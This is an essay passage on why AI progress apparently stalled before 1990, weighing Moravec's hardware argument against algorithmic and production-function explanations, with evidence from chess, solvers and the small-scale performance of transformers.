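The modern rates cannot be extended backward. If efficiency had improved 2.7 times a year for thirty years, methods of 1990 would have been about nine trillion times as efficient as those of 1960. A typical milestone system of 1990, trained with roughly 8 × 10¹⁰ operations, would then have matched a system built with 1960 methods and more than twice the training compute of GPT-3. Efficiency must have grown far more slowly, but nobody has estimated how fast it grew for AI as a whole in those years, so one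 of the formula's two inputs is unknown.

The records that do go back that far cover fields that escaped the freeze. The chess data of Thompson and colleagues begin in 1957 and their weather data in the 1950s, and both fields had access to some of the fastest machines of their time. Go programs ran on ordinary computers for most of the period, but Thompson and colleagues left out the years before 1990 because they found so little information on the computing power used. Their results support Moravec's claim that performance rose where machines got faster, but they include no comparison with a field whose machines stayed the same.

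The best modern comparisons for symbolic programs are linear programming and logic solvers, where better algorithms sped up programs about as much as better hardware did. This gives McCarthy some support, since much of symbolic AI also consisted of search. But these solvers had exactly defined problems and their progress could be measured by running time, which was not true of programs meant to understand a story. And Bixby concluded that faster computers had also made more advanced algorithms possible.

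The production functions raise a problem for Moravec's argument. Between 1975 and 1986 AI laboratories' machines hardly got faster, but a dollar came to buy about 80 times as much computing and the number of researchers rose. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, progress depends on total computing and research labor. Both grew, so AI should have sped up. To explain a stall, Moravec needs something like their other model, in which only experiments above a certain size count. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that must see in real time, but much less convincing for a program that could run overnight.

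In Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparisons, which used more than 10,000 times as much computation as a typical milestone system of 1990, the transformer had only a modest advantage. Ho and colleagues note that older designs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. A researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1985 might therefore have tested it on a workstation, seen no special benefit, and abandoned it. Other ideas missing at the time, such as those Karpathy added to the 1989 digit reader, would have helped at once.
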